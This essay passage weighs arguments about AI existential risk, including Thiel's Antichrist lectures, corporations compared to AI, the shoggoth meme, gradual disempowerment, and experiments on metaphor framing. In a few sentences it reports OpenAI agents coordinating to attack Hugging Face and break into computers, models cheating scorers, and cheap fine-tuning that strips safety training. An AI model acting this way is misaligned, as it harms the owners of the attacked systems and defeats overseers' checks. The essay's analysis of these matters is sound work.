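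The survivorship reply also doesn't apply to predictions that people could outlive. Many people were alive on 23 October 1844, the day after the Millerites expected Christ to return, and the famines Paul Ehrlich predicted would have left billions of survivors. Mistakes that people survive can also help us judge predictions of extinction. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15 million because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. That error is a reason to be a little less sure of such calculations, including the one that found a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. At most, survivorship weakens the case against someone who predicts extinction, without giving any reason to believe the prediction.

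### Whether talk of extinction distracts

Cegłowski also complains that people who focus on superintelligence are like physicists who worried only about igniting the atmosphere and forgot that they were making nuclear weapons. In fact, some of the physicists calculated whether a bomb could do this, and in June 1945 others signed the Franck Report, which urged the government not to use the bomb on Japan without warning.

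*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the premises of the argument that talk of extinction is a distraction. According to this argument, such talk brings hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate while they ask to regulate themselves, allows companies to turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. The conclusion is that it draws attention away from harms such as biased software and lost privacy.

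They doubt the first effect. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the simplest explanation is that ChatGPT impressed investors, and its success also made more people worry about extinction. More money could also pay for work on both kinds of problem. Executives signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but so did many academics and campaigners with nothing to sell. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so it would be odd to mention only the companies' interests.

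The best direct test is Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025), which reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Participants who saw headlines about AI catastrophe became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned people more in every group. This counts against the idea that people who worry more about one risk must worry less about another. It doesn't settle whether warnings of catastrophe divert legislators' time or foundations' money, which are limited.

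In May 2023 Sam Altman asked the US Senate to license powerful AI, and a month later Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a California bill aimed specifically at AI catastrophes, and the governor vetoed it. If fear of catastrophe mainly served the companies, they ought to have welcomed that bill. Their behaviour fits a narrower charge, that they find vague talk of catastrophe useful but resist it when it would lead to legal obligations.

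### Thiel's lectures

Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks the fear of technology has created a danger that most people overlook. In a 2023 lecture in Paris, he said that a world desperate to avoid a technological Armageddon had left itself open to the Antichrist, according to Reader Supported News' *The Real Stakes, and Real Story, of Peter Thiel's Antichrist Obsession*. He developed the idea in four lectures at the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco in September and October 2025. The lectures were officially off the record, but recordings reached several newspapers. *Tech billionaire Thiel claims regulators are the 'antichrist'* (Clarke, 2025) quotes him calling the secrecy "a pretty good marketing shtick".

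The fullest account of Peter Thiel's Antichrist argument is *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason. Thiel says that in this century the Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", who would gain power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising "peace and safety". That phrase comes from Paul's First Letter to the Thessalonians, which warns that sudden destruction follows when people say it. Thiel doesn't say who the Antichrist is, but he calls Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" because, he claims, they want a world government to stop science.

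Thiel's other main idea is the katechon, Greek for "restrainer". The Second Letter to the Thessalonians mentions an unnamed power that holds back a "lawless one", often identified with the Antichrist, until it is removed. Early Christians took the restrainer to be the Roman Empire. Thiel thinks the United States is the natural candidate for the restrainer, but also for the Antichrist, because a world state could grow out of American power. He already sees tax treaties, sanctions and the monitoring of bank payments as parts of such a state, and he has complained that it has become hard to hide one's money.

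Thiel repeated the lectures in Rome in March 2026, by invitation only. *Peter Thiel brings his lectures on the Antichrist to the Vatican's doorstep* (Winfield, 2026) reported that the Catholic universities first linked to the event had all denied official involvement. Thiel has also published two essays with Wolfe. *Voyages to the End of the World*, published in First Things in 2025, finds the Antichrist in four works of fiction. In the comic *Watchmen*, for example, a billionaire fakes an alien invasion that kills millions, and the frightened superpowers form a world government. The second essay, from July 2026, argues that Pope Benedict XVI privately believed he was living in the end times.

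### The worry without the Antichrist

With the theology removed, Thiel's argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some technologies, AI among them, could destroy civilisation.
2. Only an authority with power over every country could reliably stop them.
3. Frightened people will accept such an authority.
4. With no rivals and nowhere to escape to, it could become a tyranny that never ends.

He doesn't deny the first step, so he isn't arguing that AI is safe. The fourth step isn't eccentric either. The economist Bryan Caplan made much the same point without scripture in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008), arguing that a totalitarian world government would last longer than past dictatorships because its subjects would have no freer country to compare it with. Alexander admitted that his all-powerful gardener might be a Stalin. Bostrom himself wrote in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) that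 if a future invention made mass destruction easy, preventing it might require worldwide surveillance and effective global government.

The second step is the weak one. *Voyages to the End of the World* recalls a 1946 film, *One World or None*, and quotes the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who agreed that without world government there would be atomic war. Eighty years later, there has been neither a world government nor an atomic war. Countries have relied instead on deterrence, treaties and an inspectorate that can't punish anyone. Most proposals for AI are similarly modest compared with what Thiel fears. Amodei's bill would bind American companies, and *AI 2040* relies on a bargain between two governments that monitor each other. Yudkowsky's proposed worldwide ban, with airstrikes on those who refuse, is much closer to what Thiel describes, though it would cover only advanced AI, not "all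 science".

Power could also become concentrated if nobody regulated AI. A company or government that alone controlled a superintelligence might be able to rule everyone else without a treaty. Amodei includes this in his list of five risks. According to Reason, the columnist Ross Douthat suggested to Thiel that the Antichrist might use Palantir's surveillance technology. Put literally, the question is whether regulating AI or leaving it unregulated carries less total danger. In an invented example, leaving AI unregulated carries a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 3 per cent chance of permanent tyranny, and a strict global regime changes these to 4 and 7 per cent. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the regime lowers the total from 13 to 11 per cent. If the regime raised the chance of tyranny to 10 per cent instead, the total would be 14 per cent and the regime would do more harm than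 good. Thiel's sources, four works of fiction and the Bible, don't help to estimate the real chances.

### Theologians' objections

According to Farrow's *Corrupting the Katechon*, Thiel learned about the katechon, or restrainer, decades ago from the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver. Palaver is now one of his critics. Palaver's *Desacralize the Katechon, Do Not Create Empires!* (2025), first published some months before the San Francisco lectures, argues that the restrainer isn't really a Christian idea. He thinks Paul didn't write the Second Letter to the Thessalonians, though scholars disagree about its date. The restrainer keeps order by using some violence to prevent more, as many ancient myths describe, and by holding back the lawless one it also delays the return of Jesus.

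Palaver adds that the restrainer, or katechon, offers the same security that the First Letter to the Thessalonians warns against. This damages Thiel's argument more than the question of authorship does. If the Antichrist and the restrainer both promise peace and safety, the promise can't be used to tell them apart. Palaver credits Thiel with seeing how easily one could turn into the other. He is more worried about governments that see no such danger in themselves. In March 2024, a council chaired by the head of the Russian Orthodox Church declared the invasion of Ukraine a "holy war" and called Russia a katechon.

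Both men admire René Girard, the French thinker who taught Thiel at Stanford. Palaver points out that Girard came to think individuals who renounce violence and revenge do the most to delay the apocalypse. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* makes a related complaint, that Girard's work exposes violence and could never be used to make it sacred.

Others dispute the July essay. Appia Institute's *Thiel, Pope Benedict, and the Fate of U.S. Catholicism* (2026) says that Thiel misunderstands Benedict, and Farrow says it is untrue that nobody else talks about the Antichrist. Thiel and Wolfe rely heavily on hints. They conclude that Benedict suspected the liberal theologian Hans Küng, partly because the Antichrist in a story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov has a degree from Tübingen, where Küng taught. They acknowledge that Benedict had taught there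 too.

Resemblances to the Antichrist are easy to find. In a Hoover Institution interview, Thiel said that the Antichrist in Robert Hugh Benson's 1907 novel *Lord of the World* is a senator from Vermont, which had made him a little nervous about Bernie Sanders. Sanders now wants to ban superintelligence, which adds to the resemblance but is still no evidence that he is the Antichrist. *Voyages to the End of the World* itself lists earlier suspects, including Nero, Muhammad, several popes, Napoleon and Franklin Roosevelt. Anyone who rejects predictions of AI doom because past prophets were wrong should be at least as skeptical of predictions about the Antichrist.

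### Answers from supporters of regulation

Thiel's critics often reply that his Antichrist is suspiciously convenient. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, observes that the figure looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel, whose companies benefit from light rules. He reads the July essay as an attack on regulators, though most of it is about Benedict and Küng. The journalist Jay Michaelson is blunter, summarizing the Antichrist as anyone who opposes people like Thiel. This is the genetic fallacy again, with the sides reversed, because a rich man who dislikes regulators can still be right that a world authority would be dangerous.

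Thiel's defenders make the opposite mistake. In *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, Lonsdale concedes that one might ignore a stranger who raised the subject, but asks readers to consider the source, since Thiel made the first investment in Facebook. That investment does little to qualify him to predict when the apocalypse will come.

Lichtenberg's better objection is that the language closes off debate. Pope Leo XIV has called for stronger regulation of AI, as RTÉ's *Why is tech bro Peter Thiel talking about the Antichrist?* notes, and people can argue with him about which rules would work. Thiel's supporters could answer that he thinks the legionnaires are naive rather than wicked. But legislators can act on a fear of tyranny if it is stated literally. They can give a regulator narrow powers, let companies appeal to a court, and make the law expire unless they renew it. An amendment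 could address Brivael Le Pogam's complaint that Amodei has no plan for overseeing the regulators, but no amendment would satisfy somebody who believed that the regulator was preparing the way for the Antichrist.

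## Markets and corporations as existing superintelligences

Cegłowski explained the fear of superintelligence as a religion for atheists. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang thinks the fear comes from how technology companies do business.

### Chiang's argument

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) starts with Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking AI that destroys civilisation to cover the Earth with strawberry fields. Most people find this absurd, but Chiang thinks many technologists take it seriously because they already know organisations that behave this way. Start-ups try to grow exponentially, destroy their competitors and gain a monopoly. He argues that Silicon Valley imagined superintelligence as a ruthless company, though it could just as well be a mathematician proving theorems that nobody else understands.

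Chiang used to find it odd that an AI could outthink everybody yet never ask whether its plan was a good idea. Then he noticed that corporations behave the same way. The people who run them presumably have what psychologists call "insight", the ability to recognise their own condition, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. He concludes that billionaires expect a superintelligence to stop at nothing because they do so themselves.

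Chiang didn't accuse them of lying. He said that Mark Zuckerberg, who had the most to gain from a distraction, was complacent about AI. But Chiang was far more worried about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, and he found it ironic that people hoped to align an AI with human goals when nobody had done the same for Facebook. He later said that most fears about technology are really fears about how capitalism will use it, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*.

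### Slow AI

The same month, another science fiction writer, Charles Stross, called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk at a hackers' congress in Leipzig. He said AI had arrived somewhere between 1553 and 1844, the year a British law let people register a company as a separate legal person without a royal charter or an act of Parliament.

In Stross's account, each company has an official goal, such as making cars or beer, and an unstated one, which is revenue. A company without revenue goes bust or a bigger one buys it. Companies usually earn revenue by pursuing the official goal, but they can also earn it by changing the world around them. Car makers, for example, lobby for laws that favour roads over trams. Stross describes car makers and the oil, road-building and insurance industries together as a system that maximises something other than human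 welfare and kills about 1.25 million people a year.

The novelist Cory Doctorow takes the same view in Boing Boing (2017), and thinks that business leaders project their fear of their own companies onto computers. Norbert Wiener made the comparison much earlier, in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), where he described armies, bureaucracies and corporations as machines of flesh and blood.

Stross doesn't expect a superintelligence. He says an AI with a humanlike mind would sit on the sofa and watch the Super Bowl. Like Chiang, he says we should worry about corporations instead.

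### Alexander's reply

Alexander's reply to Chiang, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), accepts Chiang's comparison of corporations to superintelligent AI. Alexander says that evolution, elections, corporations and a future superintelligence can all push hard towards something other than what people value. In his example, Facebook's staff know that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge.

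He rejects the inference because a real likeness between two things can't show that one of them is imaginary. Stars resemble fusion power plants in that both run on fusion, but nobody concludes that there will never be a fusion power plant.

He also objects to the charge of projection. As a psychiatrist, he has seen amateurs misapply the idea. When a patient says her husband hates their children, they suggest that she hates them herself, and then learn that the husband was abusing them. He says such explanations are easy to make up, and jokes that Einstein, a superstar who drew money away from the humanities, naturally imagined stars that suck in everything around them. He adds that the worry didn't begin in Silicon Valley, since Bostrom was at Oxford and Yudkowsky, he thinks, was living in Chicago.

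Alexander is right about the inference, and Chiang's point about insight counts against his own position. If a corporation full of thoughtful people can behave thoughtlessly, then a system can contain insight that doesn't affect what it does. This makes the strawberry AI more plausible, which gives Premise 1 a little support.

But Alexander barely addresses Chiang's political argument, and one reader immediately complained that he hadn't answered the substance of what Chiang wrote. People have spent centuries using courts, taxes and inspectors to make corporations serve the public, and have only partly succeeded, which is modest evidence about how well they would control something faster. Corporations also build most of the leading AI systems, so anything that distorts a company's judgement can affect which systems it trains and how carefully it tests them. These are good reasons to regulate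 companies, and also reasons to worry about superintelligence.

### Where a corporation stops resembling an AI

| Feature | Corporation | Advanced AI system | Effect on the risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Works at the pace of meetings | Can work many times faster | Less time to correct mistakes |
| Copying | Must hire and train people | Copies in minutes, given enough chips | A fault can spread quickly |
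| Human staff | Needs people to carry out its plans | May need few or none | Fewer chances for someone to refuse |
| Legal liability | Courts can fine it or dissolve it | Courts can only punish its owner | Weak protection against the worst harms |
| Changing its own design | Reorganises, but still employs humans | May help to build better successors | Abilities may outgrow the overseers' |

A large company can do things that no individual can, such as build an airliner, but it does them by dividing the work into steps that people can manage. Hiring more people doesn't make each step much cleverer. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves. A regulator can therefore hire people as able as those in the company it oversees, but the overseers of a superintelligence could not hire anyone as able as the system.

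Human staff probably make the largest difference. Suppose a disastrous plan needs 20 employees, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing or telling the police. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 go along is about 12 per cent. If 20 copies of one AI all make the same decision, that chance is 90 per cent. Most of the OpenAI agents that had the chance to join the attack on Hugging Face did so.

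Employees don't decide independently either. Between 2009 and 2015 Volkswagen sold diesel cars in America with software that detected emissions tests and cleaned the exhaust properly only during them, much as AI models have learned to satisfy a scorer. Some of its engineers kept this up for years. But university researchers found the discrepancy by driving the cars on ordinary roads, the company paid billions of dollars, and American courts sent two employees to prison. This slow correction worked because the harm was also gradual.

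Liability was effective against Volkswagen because the company had money to lose and expected to survive the case. An AI's developer is in the same position for moderate harms, but a developer worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, even if it causes $100 trillion of damage.

The East India Company is the strongest example of why corporations themselves might be feared. It ruled much of India with a private army of more than 200,000 men, and kept collecting taxes during a famine in Bengal that killed millions. Parliament was able to take over its territories in 1858 because the company's directors and officers were British subjects who mostly obeyed the law. Corporations are therefore good evidence that an organisation can pursue a goal even when doing so causes people terrible harm, but much weaker evidence for Premise 3, that people may be unable to correct a system more capable than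 themselves.

### The shoggoth

In December 2022 a Twitter user called Tetraspace posted a drawing of two shoggoths, tentacled monsters from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936). One was labeled GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. The other represented the same model after further training and wore a small smiley-face mask. A New York Times column by Kevin Roose made the picture widely known in 2023.

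The monster in the picture stands for a chatbot after the first stage of its training, and the mask stands for the friendly assistant that the second stage produces. In the first stage, called pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. It can then continue a sermon, a fraudster's email or a villain's speech, and it has no single character of its own. In the second stage, people rate the model's answers, and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely.

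The picture correctly shows that the assistant is only one of the things the model can produce, and that it can be fragile. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, could undo much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the mask is misleading because later training alters the network that pretraining produced instead of just covering it. The monster also suggests an alien with a will, and pretraining on human writing gives no obvious reason to expect one. Amodei's view that later training selects among humanlike characters would explain the fragility without an alien.

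In Lovecraft's story, the shoggoths were servants that an older race had built and controlled by hypnosis, until they learned to imitate their masters and turned on them. Nothing about the two stages of training implies such a rebellion.

The picture may also put the danger in the wrong place. Since 2022 developers have greatly expanded the later training, which the picture shows as the mask, especially by rewarding models for completing tasks. Much of the cheating that METR and others have measured seems to come from those rewards.

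### Older shoggoths

Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, replied to the meme in The Economist in June 2023. They argued that markets and bureaucracies are shoggoths that people have lived with for centuries. These systems are too large for anyone to understand and can treat individuals with complete indifference, although they depend on people's knowledge and decisions. Shalizi had written in 2010 that the industrial revolution was the singularity.

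They developed the idea in an article for Science with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. Markets summarise this information in prices. If a copper mine floods, the price of copper rises, and a plumber who has never heard of the mine switches to plastic pipes. The price leaves out nearly everything about the mine except what the plumber needs. A language model similarly produces an incomplete but useful summary of what people have written. Somebody who asks one for help with a job application is, in effect, drawing on thousands of earlier applicants.

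Farrell and colleagues don't mean the comparison to be reassuring. They recall that central banks reduced the financial economy to a few variables and paid little attention to housing, which contributed to the crisis of 2008. They ask whether language models will make culture more uniform, and whether the owners of the models will profit at the expense of the writers who supply the text. Societies built institutions such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks to limit the damage from earlier technologies, and Farrell and colleagues suggest that AI will need its own.

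That advice is useful, and none of it requires a view about superintelligence. But the article also says that language models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents, and that making them larger won't change this. On his blog, Shalizi (2025) describes them less as minds than as a new form of information retrieval. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), he and Farrell repeat that it is a "category error" to think of them as developing into self-motivated agents.

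This description fits less well for systems that act on their own. A developer can connect a language model to a computer, give it a task and let it run commands, read the results and choose its next step for hours. The Science article says that language models are no more like agents than library catalogues are, but people have had to stop these systems from breaking into other computers, which has never been necessary with a catalogue. In August 2025, Farrell pointed out that even Sam Altman had begun to play down talk of human-level AI, in a passage quoted by New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies* (2025). But thirteen months later, Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing.

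Farrell and colleagues have a partial answer, because they count something as an agent only if it builds and revises models of a changing world and then designs new goals for itself. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set, so they may not qualify. They also organised themselves through a message board with coordinators and recruits, which a student of bureaucracies might understand better than a psychologist. But the danger in Premise 1 doesn't depend on new goals. Somebody still has to stop a system that breaks into other people's computers to pursue a goal it was given, and the comparison with print doesn't help with that.

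### Land and the accelerationists

Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, treats capitalism and AI as the same thing. His essay "Machinic Desire" (1993) describes the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that has to build itself out of the resources of its enemy, humanity. The literal claim is that profits pay for better machines, which bring more profits, and that machines gradually take over the work and the decisions. Hardly anyone would dispute that profits pay for machines, but the metaphor also implies that the process is heading toward a fixed end, which a feedback loop doesn't need. Alexander's Moloch metaphor similarly came to imply a will.

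Land welcomes the process even if humanity doesn't survive it. People who want to speed up capitalism or technology are called accelerationists, but they otherwise disagree widely. In a left-wing manifesto published in 2013, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams proposed using capitalism's technology to get beyond capitalism. In "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen lists Land among his patron saints and borrows his idea of a "techno-capital machine", but says it serves people. He wants fewer restrictions on AI because he thinks delays will lead to preventable deaths.

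Programmable Mutter describes the dispute in Washington as between people who want to slow AI down, following Yudkowsky's institute, and people who want to reach the "technocapital singularity" as soon as possible, following Land's ideas as adapted to Andreessen's needs.

The same analogy has led Chiang to call for regulation, Andreessen to oppose it, and Land to celebrate something he expects to replace us. The analogy can't settle who is right, because it doesn't include any view of what is valuable. Someone who thinks intelligence matters more than human beings can accept both Land's description and his conclusion, but anyone who cares about people has to ask whether markets will keep serving them. Andreessen can point to two centuries of rising incomes, but whether that continues depends on what caused the rise.

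### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues offer an explanation in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), which makes the argument about markets and states without any monsters:

1. Economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
2. AI could become a cheaper or better substitute in nearly all of these roles.
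3. Institutions would then have less reason to serve people, and those that still relied on people would lose out to those that didn't.
4. Each loss would make the others worse. People without economic power would find it harder to influence the government, for example.
5. People could lose control for good even if no AI ever tried to seize power.

The most important difference between corporations and a superintelligent AI is that corporations rely on employees, who might refuse an order. Stross noted that a company keeps an employee only while that person does the job more efficiently than software would. If software replaced all the staff, no one would be left to refuse.

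Suppose schooling a child costs a state $200,000 and later brings in $300,000 of extra tax. Even a ruler who cared nothing for children would pay for it. If AI reduced the extra tax to $50,000, the state would lose $150,000 on each child, and children's schooling would depend on the ruler's kindness or their parents' votes.

Oil states offer some evidence, because they can raise money without taxing their citizens much. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil tends to hinder democracy, though Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011 after following countries over a longer period. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one, so institutions can apparently outlast the need that helped create them, at least for some decades.

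### Whether everybody would lose power

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, objects that people would still own property. Suppose that wages are 60 per cent of all income and returns on property are 40 per cent. If machines did all the work, wages would vanish, but the income would go to the machines' owners, who are human. Humanity's total income would not fall, but people without property would lose all of theirs. The result would be an extreme concentration of power, which the notes rate as about ten times as likely as the disempowerment of all humans with alignment solved.

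Defenders of the paper reply that ownership matters only to the extent that a state will enforce it, and that control can become a formality. British tax officials still collect money in the King's name, but he has little say in how the government spends it. However, the monarchy's loss of power looks more like an ordinary seizure of power than a gradual drift. Charles I was executed in 1649, and his successors gave up their powers only after a good deal more violence and threatened violence.

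The notes also discuss why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would let themselves lose control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. Cooperation is easier in such a small group, whose members deal with each other repeatedly. One answer is that a government's AI might be loyal to the institution rather than its leader. Another is that caution may be expensive. If careful owners start with half of all wealth and earn 5 per cent a year while careless ones earn 10, after 50 years the careful owners will be about 11 times as rich, but their share will have fallen to about 9 per cent. The careful owners might not notice the danger because they would still be getting richer.

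How much all this depends on Premise 1 is partly a question of what "alignment" means. An AI that does roughly what its developer wants could still help weaken everyone else, while one that protected the long-term interests of all humanity presumably would not. According to the notes, an intermediate degree of alignment might not last, because people would use millions of AI systems to try to improve it. The notes also suggest that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent.

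The remaining objection is that gradual change gives people time to respond. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises such scenarios for including feedback that makes matters worse but none that would slow the decline, as if society would slide towards disaster without strikes, new laws or serious conflict. He expects people to react to what they believe is coming, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank because they believe it is about to fail. The largest disruptions might therefore come before very advanced AI does. The bill to ban superintelligence is a small example of this kind of reaction.

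Jedlička is probably right about the early years. But strikes and tax revolts work because employers need workers and states need tax revenue. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the process that gives people a reason to resist would also take away these means of resistance. How much the gradual pace helps therefore depends on whether people act while institutions still need them.

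## Whether metaphors change what people think

People who object to calling superintelligence a god, or the competition to build it a race, usually assume that these words change what listeners believe. Psychologists call it a framing effect when wording alone changes people's judgement. The best-known test of whether metaphors have this effect is about crime.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, an imaginary American city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two coders, who didn't know which version a student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher penalties) and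 reform (better schools, a stronger economy). Seventy-four per cent of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus.

Beforehand, 28 other people had said how a city should deal with a real virus or wild animal. They wanted to trace the virus and stop it spreading, and to hunt the animal and then kill or cage it. The students' answers about crime tended to follow the same pattern, as one would expect if people apply inferences about a metaphor's source to its target.

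Four more experiments, all online, changed how and where the metaphor appeared.

| Experiment | Answers counted | Where the metaphor appeared | "Beast" | "Virus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 455 | Several phrases | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | 246 | One word, first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | 220 | Nowhere in the report | 64% | 65% |
| 4 | 178 | One word, first sentence | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | 172 | One word, last sentence | 31% | 36% |

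The first three rows give the share of readers who proposed enforcement. In the last two experiments, readers picked one subject to investigate, and the figures give the share who picked the police or the prisons.

Experiment 3 tested whether merely thinking of a beast or a virus changes people's answers. Readers gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report that used neither word, and the two groups answered alike. The metaphor also had no clear effect when it came at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that a metaphor works by shaping how people take in what they read next. Readers seldom noticed this effect. Only 3 per cent of the students in the first experiment said the metaphor was the part of the report that influenced them most, and the great majority named the statistics.

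The same two psychologists later gave readers a list of measures to choose from. They reported in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) that the metaphor influenced even people who couldn't remember it.

Their 2011 abstract says that a single metaphor can produce larger differences of opinion than those between Democrats and Republicans. But the one-word experiment included only 82 Democrats and 57 Republicans, so its estimate of the gap between the parties was also rough.

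### Four failures to repeat the result

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that nobody in these experiments had read a version with a neutral word in place of the metaphor, so it was hard to tell whether "beast" had made readers harsher or "virus" had made them milder. They also noticed that the rest of the report said the city's "defense systems have weakened" and that it must "regain its strength". Those phrases fit either an infection or an animal attack, so they reinforced the single word at the start.

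They therefore added a version that called crime a "problem" and removed the supporting phrases for half of the readers. The metaphor had no effect in any of their four experiments, one in Dutch and three in English, with or without the supporting phrases.

The first three experiments had about 250 people each, which gave them little more than a one-in-four chance of detecting a small effect. The fourth had 1,026. Readers ranked five measures, and Steen and colleagues counted how many of each reader's top two involved enforcement. The average was 1.05 for readers given "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for the plain "problem". By a rough calculation from these averages and their spread, "beast" is unlikely to have raised the share of choices that went to enforcement by more than about 4 percentage points over "virus". The gap in the original experiments was 17 or 18 points.

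Reading about crime at all did seem to matter. In the American experiment that also asked for preferences beforehand, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15 after the report, whichever word it used. (The earlier question was about the ten largest American cities and the later one about Addison, so part of the rise may come from the change of question.)

The original researchers responded with new data. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) revisits their studies of 2008 to 2011, reports replicating the results, and makes the reasonable point that public opinion can change between studies. The list of five measures may also have been imprecise. Both teams counted a measure that combined neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach as enforcement, though it could appeal to someone who wanted to treat crime as an infection.

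If these explanations are right, the effect may be real, but it is fragile. A metaphor that stops working when opinion shifts a little or the list of answers is clumsy probably doesn't have a strong influence on policy.

### The likely size of the effect

The effect in the first crime experiment is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Pradeep Sopory and James Dillard's "The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor" (2002), a meta-analysis that pooled many earlier experiments, found an average correlation of about 0.07 when it compared metaphorical messages with literal ones. That is roughly the difference between 46.5 and 53.5 per cent of readers agreeing with something. Stephanie Van Stee's 2018 meta-analysis also found a small advantage for metaphors.

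Those averages don't compare one metaphor with another, and journals are more likely to publish experiments that find an effect. The averages and the null result from 1,026 people together suggest that one metaphor in a short text usually shifts support for a policy by between zero and seven percentage points.

A seven-point difference could still decide a close vote, and people hear some metaphors thousands of times. In Experiment 4, readers of the "beast" version were more likely to look for information about police and prisons, which might have confirmed their first impression. Thibodeau and Boroditsky suggest that a metaphor's influence could build up in this way, but they tested each reader only once. A survey of readers also wouldn't detect the influence Maas describes at earlier stages of policymaking, such as on which experts take up a technology.

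### What Americans compare AI to

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited 12,933 people, about a thousand in each of 12 months, to complete the sentence "AI is like" and give a reason. To keep out answers written by chatbots, they disabled copying and pasting and removed 276 responses that looked too much like ChatGPT's. The final dataset had about 11,800 metaphors.

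A language model converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and an algorithm grouped similar answers into 50 clusters. The researchers then merged these by hand into 20. For example, they joined answers about stringing ideas together with answers about a chef combining ingredients, and named the merged cluster "synthesizer".

The most common comparisons were with a tool and a brain, at 10 per cent each, followed by a search engine at 9 per cent. Genies and other magical beings made up 4 per cent and gods 1 per cent. None of the 20 groups of metaphors was about weapons, races, foreign countries or corporations, but people were asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, so they were very unlikely to mention an arms race. Even the genies and gods were mostly benign, since people tended to choose them for their abilities or knowledge.

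Over the period, the share of metaphors that treated AI as human rose by 34 per cent. Comparisons to teachers, friends, assistants and gods became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines became less common. Warmth scores rose by 41 per cent and competence scores fell by 8 per cent.

Software produced these scores, and some are odd. It measured warmth by comparing each answer with lists of words that people associate with warmth or coldness. It rated "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" as warm, and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. Random mistakes would largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but the score of a single metaphor is not very reliable.

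Making Science Public's *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI* describes nearly the opposite trend, from oracles and wizards in 2024 to funhouse mirrors, Ouija boards and "theft-tech" in 2025. Its writer compiled both lists of metaphors with Anthropic's Claude. The earlier list reflected public discussion and marketing, while the later came from academic literature, so the difference may show only that academics are more critical than advertisers. Both trends could also be real if scholars grew warier of AI while the public grew fonder of it. The survey by Cheng and colleagues ended almost two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the public may feel differently now.

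### Why the survey can't show that metaphors build trust

Cheng and colleagues also asked people how far they trusted AI and whether they were willing to use it. Together, the date, people's age, gender and ethnicity, and how often they used AI explained 12 per cent of the variation in trust. People's choice among the 20 metaphors explained another 3 per cent, and the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness another 6 per cent. For willingness to use AI, the corresponding figures were 10, 2 and 5 per cent.

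People who compared AI to a brain or a god trusted it more than others did, and people who compared it to a thief trusted it less. When writers call superintelligence a god as a warning, some readers may find the word reassuring.

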